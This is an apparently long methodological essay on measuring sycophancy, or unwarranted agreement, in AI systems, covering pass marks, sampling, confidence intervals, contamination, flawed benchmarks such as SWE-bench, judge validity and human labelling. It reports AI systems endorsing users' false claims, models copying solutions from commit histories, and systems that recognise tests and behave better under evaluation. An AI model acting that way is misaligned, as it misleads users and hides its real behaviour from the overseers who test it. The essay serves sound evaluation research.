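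The right choice depends on the use. Someone who asks about a tree in a thunderstorm mainly needs to get indoors, so sound advice may be enough. A bank customer who wrongly believes that an overdraft is free will probably act on that belief again, so leaving the belief uncorrected is more harmful. An evaluator who expects several kinds of reader can report the three categories separately. This follows *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to identify the components of what they are measuring, and to measure them separately or at least keep them from distorting the result.

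The definition must also specify what makes a claim false. For example, a user who writes that water boils at 100°C is right at sea level but wrong on a mountain. The evaluator can leave out claims whose truth depends on unstated conditions, but should say so, because users often make them.

The choice of scorer may change the definition of the behaviour without anyone noticing. The International Network warns that deciding to automate scoring can push evaluators towards whatever a machine scores easily. For example, a program can find the words "you're right" in a reply much more easily than it can tell whether the user would come away misinformed. An evaluator who used the phrase as the indicator would be measuring only how the reply is worded.

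### Fix the claim, the use and the pass mark before scoring

Evaluators who make these decisions after seeing the scores can choose the ones that produce the result they want. If a company's limit is 12%, the polite system passes only if partial concessions don't count. The team may believe that partial concessions are harmless, but readers can't tell whether it would have believed this if the system had passed even with them counted.

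Repeated testing creates a similar problem. Suppose a system's true rate is 6%, and the company will release it only if the measured rate is below 5%. On a random set of 400 messages, the system will score below 5% about 17% of the time by chance. If the team tries five independent sets and reports the lowest score, the chance of passing is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%.

A stricter rule would require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below 5%. With 400 messages, that allows at most 11 endorsements, whereas the simple rule allows 19. A system with a true rate of 6% would pass a single test under the stricter rule less than 1% of the time. However, some systems with acceptable rates will also fail, so the company should choose a rule based on whether it would be worse to pass an unacceptable system or fail an acceptable one.

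Before scoring the bank's helpline system, the team might write a plan to test the claim that it endorses fewer than 5% of customers' false statements about accounts and fees. The bank would use the result to decide on release. Partial concessions would count as endorsements, and the team would report silent replies separately. It would draw 400 messages at random from a described pool, score each reply once, and pass the system if it found no more than 11 endorsements. The plan should also set a standard for the judge, because the count depends on the accuracy of the judge's verdicts.

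The International Network similarly tells evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run an evaluation. Its guidance mainly concerns existing capability tests and excludes evaluations of propensities such as unwarranted agreement, which measure how likely a system is to behave in a certain way. But the argument for deciding in advance applies at least as strongly to propensity evaluations, because a test of behaviour rarely has an answer key to limit the evaluator's choices.

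NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations, also begins with defining objectives, but it is still a draft. NIST released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It appears not to have published a final version by early October, and the International Network's guidance, which builds on the document, still linked to the initial draft in July. An evaluator can use the draft as advice but should not cite it as a settled NIST guideline.

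A team that fixes its plan in advance can still learn from early results. Wallach and colleagues expect evaluators to refine their definitions when they find out what is feasible, and reading real replies is the easiest way to discover cases that nobody thought of. The team can do this on a pilot set of perhaps 50 messages, record each change and the reason for it, and then apply the final rules to fresh messages. If it has to change a rule after the main test, it should report the score under both versions.

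### What published benchmarks report

Makers of published benchmarks often skip some of these steps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed benchmarks for large language models from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The review started with 46,114 papers, published from 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and from 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, screening by a language model to 522, and review by 29 experts to 445. One reviewer coded each paper with a shared questionnaire on what the benchmark was meant to measure (the "phenomenon"), its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims.

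| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Paper defines the phenomenon | 78.2% of papers |
| Definition is contested | 47.8% of definitions |
| Paper offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% of papers |
| Paper compares results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% of papers |
| Paper compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% of papers |
| Paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% of papers |

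About 41% of the papers (0.782 × 0.522, from the first two rows) both defined their phenomenon and used a widely agreed definition. This gives a rough idea of how often a reader can take a benchmark's name at face value. People disagree about what "harmless" means, and a benchmark maker cannot settle the matter, so using a contested definition is not a mistake. But a reader has to look up the definition before comparing two scores for harmlessness.

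Bean and colleagues used a fairly lenient standard for the 53.4% figure. They counted papers that used real coding tasks, and also papers that suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Probably far fewer papers had evidence that would have satisfied Cronbach and Meehl.

The review itself required judgement, and its reviewers often disagreed. A second reviewer coded a random sample of 46 papers, and the mean agreement across 30 questions was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa. This statistic is 1 when two coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by choosing evenly at random among the options:

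kappa = (observed agreement − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k), where k is the number of options

For a yes-or-no question, a kappa of 0.524 means the two coders gave the same answer about 76% of the time. The exact percentages in the table therefore deserve some caution, although coding errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 78.2% and 16.0%. The review also leaves out tests that companies run internally, so it describes academic practice up to 2024.

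### Choosing messages that represent the rest

The items in a test are a sample of the many more that the evaluator could have used. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is easy to get. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. More than half used at least some targeted sampling, which means defining the range of possible tasks and deliberately choosing items from it.

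Data chosen for convenience may have features that an evaluation designer would not choose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score on them does not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

Popular misconceptions, such as the lightning claim, are a poor sample of users' mistakes, though they would be a convenient source of test items for unwarranted agreement. Many web pages correct them, so a system has probably learned the corrections. Users also make mistakes that no website has corrected, such as misreading a clause in a loan agreement.

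Suppose the polite system endorses 10% of false claims about trivia, 20% of those about money and 30% of those about medicine. If all 400 messages concern trivia, it will score about 10%. But suppose that in actual use, 20% of false claims concern trivia, 50% money and 30% medicine. The rate that users experience is then

0.2 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 30% = 21%

Adding another 4,000 trivia messages would leave the score at about 10%. To correct the score, the evaluator has to sample each topic separately and weight the results by how often the topic comes up. Records of real conversations are the best source for the weights. Before a system has any users, the evaluator can only guess the weights, so they should also report the rate for each topic to let readers apply their own.

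The messages should also be hard enough to distinguish between systems, which the lightning claim can't do if every current system corrects it. Some messages should contain true claims, because otherwise a system that contradicts every claim would get a perfect score. The evaluator can write each claim in several ways, since Bean and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording.

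However, rewording adds less information than it seems to. If the evaluator writes 100 claims in four versions each, the test has 400 messages, but a system that endorses one version of a claim will often endorse the others. With a correlation of 0.8 between versions, the 400 messages carry about as much information on the overall rate as 400 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.8), or 118, unrelated messages. An evaluator who treats all 400 as unrelated will report a confidence interval that is much too narrow.

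### The rate on these messages and the rate on all such messages

A score can be used to estimate how the system does on the 400 messages in the test or how it does on all messages of the same kind, and people easily confuse the two. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The two often have similar estimates but different margins of error, because only the margin for generalized accuracy depends on which messages were sampled.

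Consider the polite system again, and assume that the verdicts are correct. Suppose it has a 50% chance of endorsing the false claim in 80 of the messages and never does so in the other 320. Its expected rate on the test is 10%. The evaluator runs each message K times and averages the results. For the rate on these 400 messages, the only source of error is the system's inconsistency from run to run:

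variance = (average of p(1 − p)) ÷ 400K = 0.05 ÷ 400K

where p is the chance of endorsement on a given message. For the rate on all such messages, the evaluator must add the variation in p between messages, which is 0.04 here:

variance = 0.04 ÷ 400 + 0.05 ÷ 400K

The 95% margins of error are about twice the square roots of these variances.

| Runs per message | Margin for the rate on these 400 messages | Margin for the rate on all such messages |
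|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.2 points | ±2.9 points |
| 10 | ±0.7 points | ±2.1 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±2.0 points |

With unlimited runs, the evaluator would know the rate on the 400 messages exactly, but the wider claim would still have a margin of 2 points, which only new messages could reduce. If a second system scored 11.5% after ten runs per message, the evaluator could fairly conclude that it did worse on this test, but could be much less sure that it would do worse on a fresh set of messages.

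NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks, including the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and reports that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The standard error is usually calculated as the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. NIST notes that this formula gives valid confidence intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

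Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, a standard method in other fields that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI system's ability. These models need more assumptions, but they give narrower intervals when the assumptions hold. They also show where the variation in results comes from. For example, a set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one about whether logical statements are valid. The language models' results varied more between questions on the table task and more between repeated attempts on the logic task. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore favour new questions for the table task and repeated runs for the logic task.

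These intervals account for random variation in which messages were sampled from a population. They don't cover the error from testing only trivia, so the evaluator still has to argue that the population is the right one.

### When the system has seen the test

Contamination occurs when a system's training data includes test items or close copies of them. The system may then do well from memory. Contamination usually raises scores on capability tests. It would usually lower the measured rate of unwarranted agreement, because a system trained on the test messages and their corrections would learn to correct those particular claims.

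Suppose a developer's training data included 100 of the 400 messages, and the system now never endorses the claims in them. If it still endorses 10% of the other 300, it will score 7.5% overall. To detect this, the evaluator could write new messages of the same kind and compare the system's rates on the new and published messages. A system with a true rate of 10% would endorse none of the claims in 100 messages only about three times in 100,000, so finding no endorsements on 100 published messages and a 10% rate on new ones would be strong evidence of contamination.

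Answers can also leak during a test. In the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, AI systems make changes to real software projects. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

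Evaluators usually keep test items private so that developers cannot train models on them. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a scheme that NIST launched in July 2026, in which outside experts can submit datasets and NIST runs AI models on them without letting developers train on the data. The scheme will start with models that process both images and text. However, outsiders cannot find mistakes in items they cannot see. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing a random portion of the items or letting outside reviewers inspect them in confidence.

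### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose 20 of the 400 claims presumed false are actually true. A perfectly accurate system would agree with all 20, and the evaluator would report 5% unwarranted agreement. The system would then fail the company's requirement that the rate be below 5%.

How an evaluator looks for such mistakes affects how common they seem. If the evaluator checks only the messages on which the accurate system "failed", all of them will be faulty, even though only 5% of the messages in the whole test are. A milder form of this problem affects how a well-known audit should be interpreted.

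SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An AI system has to repair the code, and automated tests determine whether the repair counts as correct. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

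The audit found material faults in the tests or the problem description for at least 59.4% of the 138 problems. For 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the repair and rejected other repairs that worked. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI selected problems that o3 struggled with, and these were more likely to be faulty because a faulty test can make a model fail. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full 500, which is the minimum for the whole set if the reviewers were right. If 5% of the 362 unaudited problems were also faulty, the total would be about 20%.

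o3's success on those 362 problems does not establish how many of them are faulty. A test lenient enough to pass broken repairs would make a problem look easy, so an audit of failures would tend to miss it. A test that is too narrow might also escape notice if the model remembered the original repair from its training data. To find such faults, an auditor would also have to check a random sample of the problems that models solve.

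OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a better, though imperfect, replacement. It is broader, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. But in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the estimate covers all 731 public tasks, which would mean about 220 are broken.

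The figures from the two audits refer to different sets of problems.

| Benchmark | Problems the figure refers to | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently | At least 59.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | The 731 tasks in the public set | About 30%, by OpenAI's estimate |
| SWE-bench Pro | The 731 tasks in the public set | About 30%, by OpenAI's estimate |

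The 59.4% is high partly because OpenAI looked where faults were most likely, so it does not show that SWE-bench Verified is worse than SWE-bench Pro. Known faults affect a smaller share of the full SWE-bench Verified set than of SWE-bench Pro, although most Verified problems were not in this audit. OpenAI may also have defined a fault differently in the two audits. Its own models are scored on these tests, so it has a stake in both results, which is one reason to want outside reviewers as well.

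For an evaluator with 400 messages, the simplest approach is to have someone check every claim against a reliable source before the first run. With many thousands of messages, the evaluator can check a random sample to estimate an upper limit on the share that are faulty. If a careful check of 100 random messages finds no faults, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the pool are faulty. That limit may be good enough for a rate of 30%, but it is much too loose for a pass mark of 5%.

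## Compare the scores with other measures and with behaviour in use

A test with sound items can still produce scores that reflect something other than the intended behaviour. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the scores with three kinds of data. Other measures of unwarranted agreement provide convergent evidence, measures of different behaviours provide discriminant evidence, and records of what systems do in use provide criterion evidence. Criterion evidence matters most to anyone who wants to act on the score.

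### Two behaviours, two methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed collecting convergent and discriminant evidence in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure several traits by several methods and correlate every set of scores with every other. They need more than one method to tell whether scores correlate because they reflect the same trait or because the same method produced them.

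Suppose an evaluator tests 30 systems for unwarranted agreement and for refusal (the share of harmful requests that a system declines). A judge scores each system's replies to fixed messages. Separately, trained people hold conversations with each system and record how often it shows each behaviour. The invented results below are correlations across the 30 systems. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between repeats of the same measurement.

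| | Agreement, judge | Refusal, judge | Agreement, people | Refusal, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, judge | (0.95) | | | |
| Refusal, judge | 0.75 | (0.95) | | |
| Agreement, people | 0.35 | 0.07 | (0.64) | |
| Refusal, people | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.25 | (0.64) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics paper that uses the matrix, lists Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading it. One rule is that measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. Here the judge's scores for unwarranted agreement correlate at 0.35 with people's scores for the same behaviour, but at 0.75 with the judge's scores for refusal.

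The likely explanation is a method effect, meaning that something about the judge influences both of its scores. A judge that scores courtesy as agreement might also score an apologetic opening ("I'm sorry, this is a sensitive subject") as a refusal, even when the reply goes on to help, so polite systems would score high on both. If the two behaviours were that closely related, the correlation should also be high in the human-run conversations, but it is only 0.25 there.

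The matrix also allows an estimate of how large the effect is. Assume that each score is the sum of a trait, a method effect and random error, that the judge's method effect is unrelated to the people's, and that each method picks up both traits equally well. Then:

correlation between the two traits = 0.07 ÷ 0.35 = 0.2

trait's share of the variation in the judge's scores = (0.95 − 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.25

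The remaining reliable variation, 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, comes from the judge's method. The same calculation for the human-run conversations gives a trait share of about 0.49. The behaviour therefore accounts for about twice as much of the variation in the people's scores as in the judge's, although the people's scores are much less reliable. Correcting for random error, by dividing 0.35 by the square root of 0.95 × 0.64, raises the correlation between methods only to 0.45, so random error does not explain their weak agreement.

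The two methods differ in setting as well as scorer, so the judge may not be the only cause. Systems may behave differently in long conversations. To separate these explanations, the evaluator can have people score the replies to the fixed messages and the judge score the conversations. If people and the judge disagree about the same replies, the scoring is at fault.

### Why two judges can agree and both be wrong

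Evaluators often check a judge by running a second one, but this can fail when both make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, the judge marked 120 of 400 replies as endorsements, and 80 of those were courteous corrections. Suppose a second judge marks the same 40 real endorsements and 70 of the same 80 corrections. The judges agree on 390 replies, or 97.5%, but they report endorsement rates of 30% and 27.5% for a system whose true rate is 10%.

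If the second judge had instead made 80 mistakes at random among the 360 replies that endorse nothing, the two would have shared only about 18 mistakes and agreed on about 69% of replies. Shared errors therefore raise agreement. An evaluator who sees 97.5% agreement but has no reference labels cannot tell whether the judges are both accurate or share a fault.

In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) argue that agreement between two evaluations is informative about one of them only if we know something about the validity of the other. They describe an extreme case from TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems. In 2024 the organisers of one TREC track assessed results with UMBRELA, a tool based on a language model. Two researchers who knew this submitted a system that reordered its results according to UMBRELA's output, and it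 rated well because the system and the evaluation used the same process.

A single judge can also create a correlation between two behaviours. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found a correlation of 0.40 between penalty scores for sycophancy and for untruthfulness across 8,830 cases. One judge produced both scores in a single call, and 94% of the truthfulness scores were at the lowest possible value. The paper treats the correlation as a pattern within one evaluator's scores, not as independent evidence that sycophantic replies are less accurate.

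A common precaution is to bar judge models from scoring models by their own provider, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) did. This guards against favouritism, but judges from different providers can still misread courtesy in the same way. The study also had people rate 300 of the 2,500 responses, so it could check how closely the judges' scores matched the human ratings on each trait.

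An evaluator usually learns more by comparing the scores with a measure that works differently. For unwarranted agreement, this could be a set of multiple-choice questions asked with and without the user's false claim. A simple rule then counts how often the system's answer changes. The two measures will not give identical rates. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which switching between multiple-choice and open-ended wording shifted measured safety by 5 to 20 percentage points. But if both measures put the same systems near the top, mistaking courtesy for agreement can't be what put them there.

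### Benchmarks that share a name

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent test of whether benchmarks of the same behaviour agree. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 benchmarks for analysis. They grouped these by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and correlated the benchmarks' rankings of the models.

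Capability benchmarks with the same label usually agreed, but benchmarks that shared a refusal, safety detection or bias label often had correlations that were near zero or negative. A buyer who chose a different bias benchmark could therefore get a very different ranking. A safety concept may have several parts that vary separately, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made.

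They also found method effects. When they predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from shared concept and shared scoring format together, format had the larger coefficient (0.275 against 0.138). When they reduced format to two categories, scored by a language model or not, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept fell to −0.058. Whether a language model scored both benchmarks therefore predicted their correlation better than whether both measured the same concept, such as refusal.

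Their clearest case of a misleading name is BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Rankings on BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether models turn down harmless requests, worked as intended. Models that scored well on refusal tended to score badly on over-refusal.

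Even a single benchmark may combine several behaviours. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined the results of 81 models on four datasets that might measure refusal of harmful requests. On three of them almost every model passed almost every item, so the scores could hardly distinguish between models. For the fourth, HarmBench, they analysed 398 items using item response theory. With a single trait, the two-parameter version of this method estimates one ability for each model and two values for each item, its difficulty and its discrimination (how sharply it separates models of higher and lower ability):

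chance that a model passes an item = σ(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. If refusal were one trait, a single ability per model should predict the results about as well as several. The team hid 20% of the results and predicted them. The best version with one ability typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 72%. A version with separate abilities for direct requests, requests set within a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text gave it about 77%. (These percentages convert log-losses of 0.322 and 0.258.) A model's HarmBench score therefore mixes its willingness to reproduce song lyrics with its willingness to help with weapons, at least among these models.

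Results for sycophancy are similar. *PARROT* (2025) reports that the four tests in Syco-bench, which include taking sides in a dispute and accepting a user's delusions, correlate with each other at less than 0.3. This may be largely because the tests cover different behaviours. Other benchmarks vary too. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, SycEval varies the timing and strength of a user's objection, SYCON-Bench counts how many rounds of objection a model withstands, and ELEPHANT measures excessive protection of the user's self-image. A system could flatter people about their poems but not give in to them on arithmetic. Someone testing for unwarranted agreement should therefore expect strong correlations only with tests that also involve endorsing false claims.

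*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) tests a questionnaire for rating how sycophantic a chatbot is. A chatbot built to be highly sycophantic scored higher than one built to be less so, which is good evidence that the scale responds to the behaviour. But higher sycophancy ratings also went with higher empathy ratings. Sycophantic chatbots may come across as more empathetic, or raters may mistake warmth for sycophancy. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by also testing a chatbot that is warm but corrects users' mistakes.

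*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared several deception metrics with human ratings of 60 dialogues, 15 from each of four tasks. The metric that best matched the ratings measures how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth. Metrics that count false statements did less well. The sample is small, but the result suggests that unwarranted agreement could also be evaluated by measuring what the user believes after reading the reply.

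### Separating the behaviour from general capability

Ren and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* (2024) that safety scores may correlate with each other because more capable models do better at everything. According to Desai and colleagues, the study found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed a score for general capability. A developer could then report safety progress after simply training a larger model. Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in their newer data, where benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other.

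The same difficulty arises with sycophancy tests. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.73 between models' accuracy and their sycophancy rate, which means the two share about 53% of their variation (−0.73 squared). The sycophancy rate correlated less strongly, at 0.51, with the regression rate, another measure of how opinions change answers. Less knowledgeable models may yield more readily because they have less reason to resist, or the test may partly measure knowledge.

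An evaluator can check whether two tests still agree among equally capable systems. Suppose two tests of unwarranted agreement correlate at 0.60 and each correlates with general capability at −0.70. The correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of capability is

(0.60 − 0.70 × 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70²) = 0.22

Adjusting for capability removes most of the apparent convergence, so the correlation of 0.60 was weak evidence for a separate tendency to yield. The tests may still be valid, because capability may itself make systems less prone to yield, in which case the adjustment also removes some of the real differences in behaviour.

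Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, offers a more complete model of what goes into a score. It separates a model's scale (its number of parameters), its capabilities, and errors peculiar to each benchmark:

capability = effect of scale × log(number of parameters) + remainder

transformed score = weighted sum of capabilities + benchmark-specific error

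The transformation accounts for guessing on multiple-choice questions and for scores that level off near 100%. Among older approaches, factor analysis (the usual method in psychology) does not account for scale, and observational scaling laws (which predict performance from summaries of other benchmark scores) do not account for benchmark-specific error.

Kearns used results for 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that scale predicted. Ordinary factor analysis produced a dominant factor accounting for 72% of the shared variation, which Kearns suspected was largely a proxy for scale. In his own factor model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. A version with the transformed scores but no term for scale produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the transformation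 seems to explain most of the difference from the ordinary analysis. Adding scale improved two statistics that balance fit against complexity, but worsened several other measures of fit.

Kearns also hid one task at a time, fitted the models to the lower 80% of its scores and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for his model, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for scale alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and a single task accounted for about 70% of it. The case for separating the three components is sensible, but this comparison does not establish that his model predicts new benchmarks better than observational scaling laws do.

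### How few systems the correlations rest on

For a correlation between benchmarks, the sample size is the number of systems tested, however many messages each one answered. Few studies test thousands of systems. The table shows the approximate 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.60.

| Number of systems | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.28 to 0.93 |
| 18 | 0.18 to 0.83 |
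| 53 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.50 to 0.68 |

With only seven systems, a correlation of 0.60 is compatible with no relation at all. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools. In the first seven models, safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, correlated at −0.64 with the ability to recognise harmless records of agent behaviour in the R-Judge benchmark. Models that declined more harmful tasks seemed to mistake more harmless records for harmful ones. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the team drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

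Even these intervals are too narrow if the models are related, and models from the same developer often share training data and methods. When Wang and colleagues left out one developer at a time, the correlation for the remaining models ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. Their strongest adjusted result was a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of harmful compliance, across 19 models. Resampling whole developers gave an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, so scores on the two tests are probably positively correlated, but the strength of the correlation is very uncertain.

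In the invented matrix, 30 systems would give intervals of roughly −0.01 to 0.63 around 0.35 and 0.53 to 0.87 around 0.75. The evaluator has reason to suspect the judge but should not put much weight on the estimate that 70% of the variation comes from its method. Testing more systems would narrow the intervals, and it need not be expensive. Desai and colleagues have published their models' scores, so the maker of a new benchmark can run it on a subset of the same models and compare the results.

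### From test scores to real use

The bank in the earlier example wants to know how often its helpline will leave customers' mistakes uncorrected. Criterion evidence compares scores with an outcome of this kind. It is concurrent if the evaluator collects both at about the same time, and predictive if the scores come first. Predictive evidence fits the bank's decision better, because the bank must decide whether to release the system before any customers have talked to it.

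The evaluator should report how far the predicted rates were from the observed ones, as well as the correlation, because a test can rank systems correctly and still understate how often they fail. Suppose three systems score 3%, 8% and 13% on the test and later endorse 15%, 20% and 25% of customers' false claims. The correlation is 1, so the bank could use the test to choose between them. But a rule that a system may be released if it scores below 5% would allow the release of a system that endorses 15% of false claims in use.

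NIST (2025) compared fixed prompts with use by people in the pilot of its ARIA programme, which assesses the risks and impacts of AI. The pilot covered a travel planner, a meal planner and an application that discusses television series without revealing their plots. In the field tests, people chatted with each application for as long as they liked to pursue an assigned goal, such as planning a meal that suited their diet. NIST combined annotators' labels and users' opinions into a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. The fixed-prompt scores used only annotators' labels, so the last column below averages the field results for the same five annotator questions.

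| Application | Fixed prompts | Field test | Field test, same five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.36 | 2.13 |
| Television | 2.29 | 4.29 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 2.80 | 2.84 |

NIST warns against comparing applications with each other because each had a different task. But within each application, the fixed prompts predicted the field result poorly. The travel planner looked safer on fixed prompts than in the field, and the meal planner looked much riskier. The choice of prompts may partly explain this. The meal planner had only eight, including requests for a nut allergy, for coeliac disease and for burgers "the more raw, the better", which few ordinary users would combine.

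The field testers were working through scenarios in a study, so even their results may differ from those of real customers. Three applications are also far too few to estimate how well fixed prompts predict field results in general. Makers of safety benchmarks interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) described persistent threats to external validity, and one feared that benchmarks could give developers a false sense of safety.

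A bank that deploys only one system can't correlate scores across systems, but it can compare topics. If the test finds more unwarranted agreement about overdrafts than about opening hours, a sample of helpline conversations should show the same difference.

### Systems that recognise a test

Test scores can also fail to predict behaviour in use because of evaluation awareness, where a system recognises a test and behaves differently as a result. Test messages are often easy to recognise. They may be unusually tidy, contain exactly one false claim and be unrelated to anything the user wants to do.

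Suppose a system recognises 60% of the test messages as a test, endorses 4% of the false claims in those, and endorses 20% of the others. Its score is

0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 20% = 10.4%

If it mistakes only 5% of real customers' messages for a test, its rate in use is

0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 20% = 19.2%

A system that became better at spotting tests would get a lower score without treating customers any differently. Convergent evidence may not reveal this, because the judge's fixed messages and the human-run conversations in the matrix are both tests, and a system that recognises both will behave well in both. Differences in how well systems spot tests would affect both sets of scores, which could even make the two methods agree more closely.

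An experiment can help estimate the size of the effect. The evaluator writes each of the 400 false claims in two versions, one as a typical test item and one as a real customer might write it, with irrelevant details and typing errors. If the system endorses 10% of the claims in the first version and 16% in the second, the difference of 6 points has a margin of error of about 4.6 points, even if the evaluator treats the two sets as unrelated, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

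The realistic wording might also have made the mistakes harder to notice. To check, the evaluator can ask the system in a separate session whether each message comes from a test, then see whether the difference is concentrated in claims where its answer changed between versions. This check isn't conclusive, because the system's stated guess may not match what influenced its reply. Comparing test scores with a sample of real conversations on the same topics doesn't rely on the guess, but other differences between the messages could still affect the result.

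## Collect human labels and interpret their agreement

When a judge's scores conflict with another measure, the evaluator has to find out which replies the judge got wrong. If the dimension is unwarranted agreement, people create reference labels by reading a sample of the replies and recording whether each one endorses the user's false claim. Evaluators usually decide how far to trust these labels by measuring how often the labellers agree with each other.

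### Who labels, and with what instructions

The right labellers depend on what the label should record. Someone who knows nothing about banking can tell whether a reply contradicts a customer's statement about overdraft fees, if the evaluator supplies the correct fact. Ordinary customers may be better than bank staff at judging whether the reply would leave a customer misinformed, because staff would pick up a hint that a customer would miss. Medical replies may need to be labelled by clinicians, because the replies can be wrong in ways that a fact sheet does not cover.

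*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 language models with human labellers on a task that suits experts. Three people scored each of 1,994 AI answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer. The labellers were North American professionals with a degree, relevant knowledge and experience of similar work. They began with model examples and then did a pilot of 350 tasks in which the team checked every label. They had to reach 80% accuracy in the pilot before starting the main work, during which the team held weekly evaluation sessions.

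Such a narrow group is reasonable when there is a reference answer, but would be a poor choice for judging whether a remark is offensive. For that question, the D3code dataset has labels from 4,309 people in 21 countries, balanced by gender and age (Korn and Welty, 2026, *Building better AI benchmarks*).

Labellers also need a codebook, a written set of definitions, examples and rulings on borderline cases. For unwarranted agreement, the codebook would define endorsement and correction, specify whether partial concessions count, and include several courteous corrections as examples of replies that do not endorse anything.

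Disagreements between labellers are easier to interpret when distinct behaviours have separate labels. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of harmful social behaviour in chatbots, distinguishes deference, which means going along with users' claims "even when they are wrong or questionable", from flattery, which means unsolicited praise. With a single label for sycophancy, two labellers might disagree about a reply that praises the user and then corrects the mistake, and the evaluator could not tell why. A codebook for unwarranted agreement could borrow the definition of deference but would have to drop "questionable", because the dimension covers only false claims.

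### Keep the labels independent

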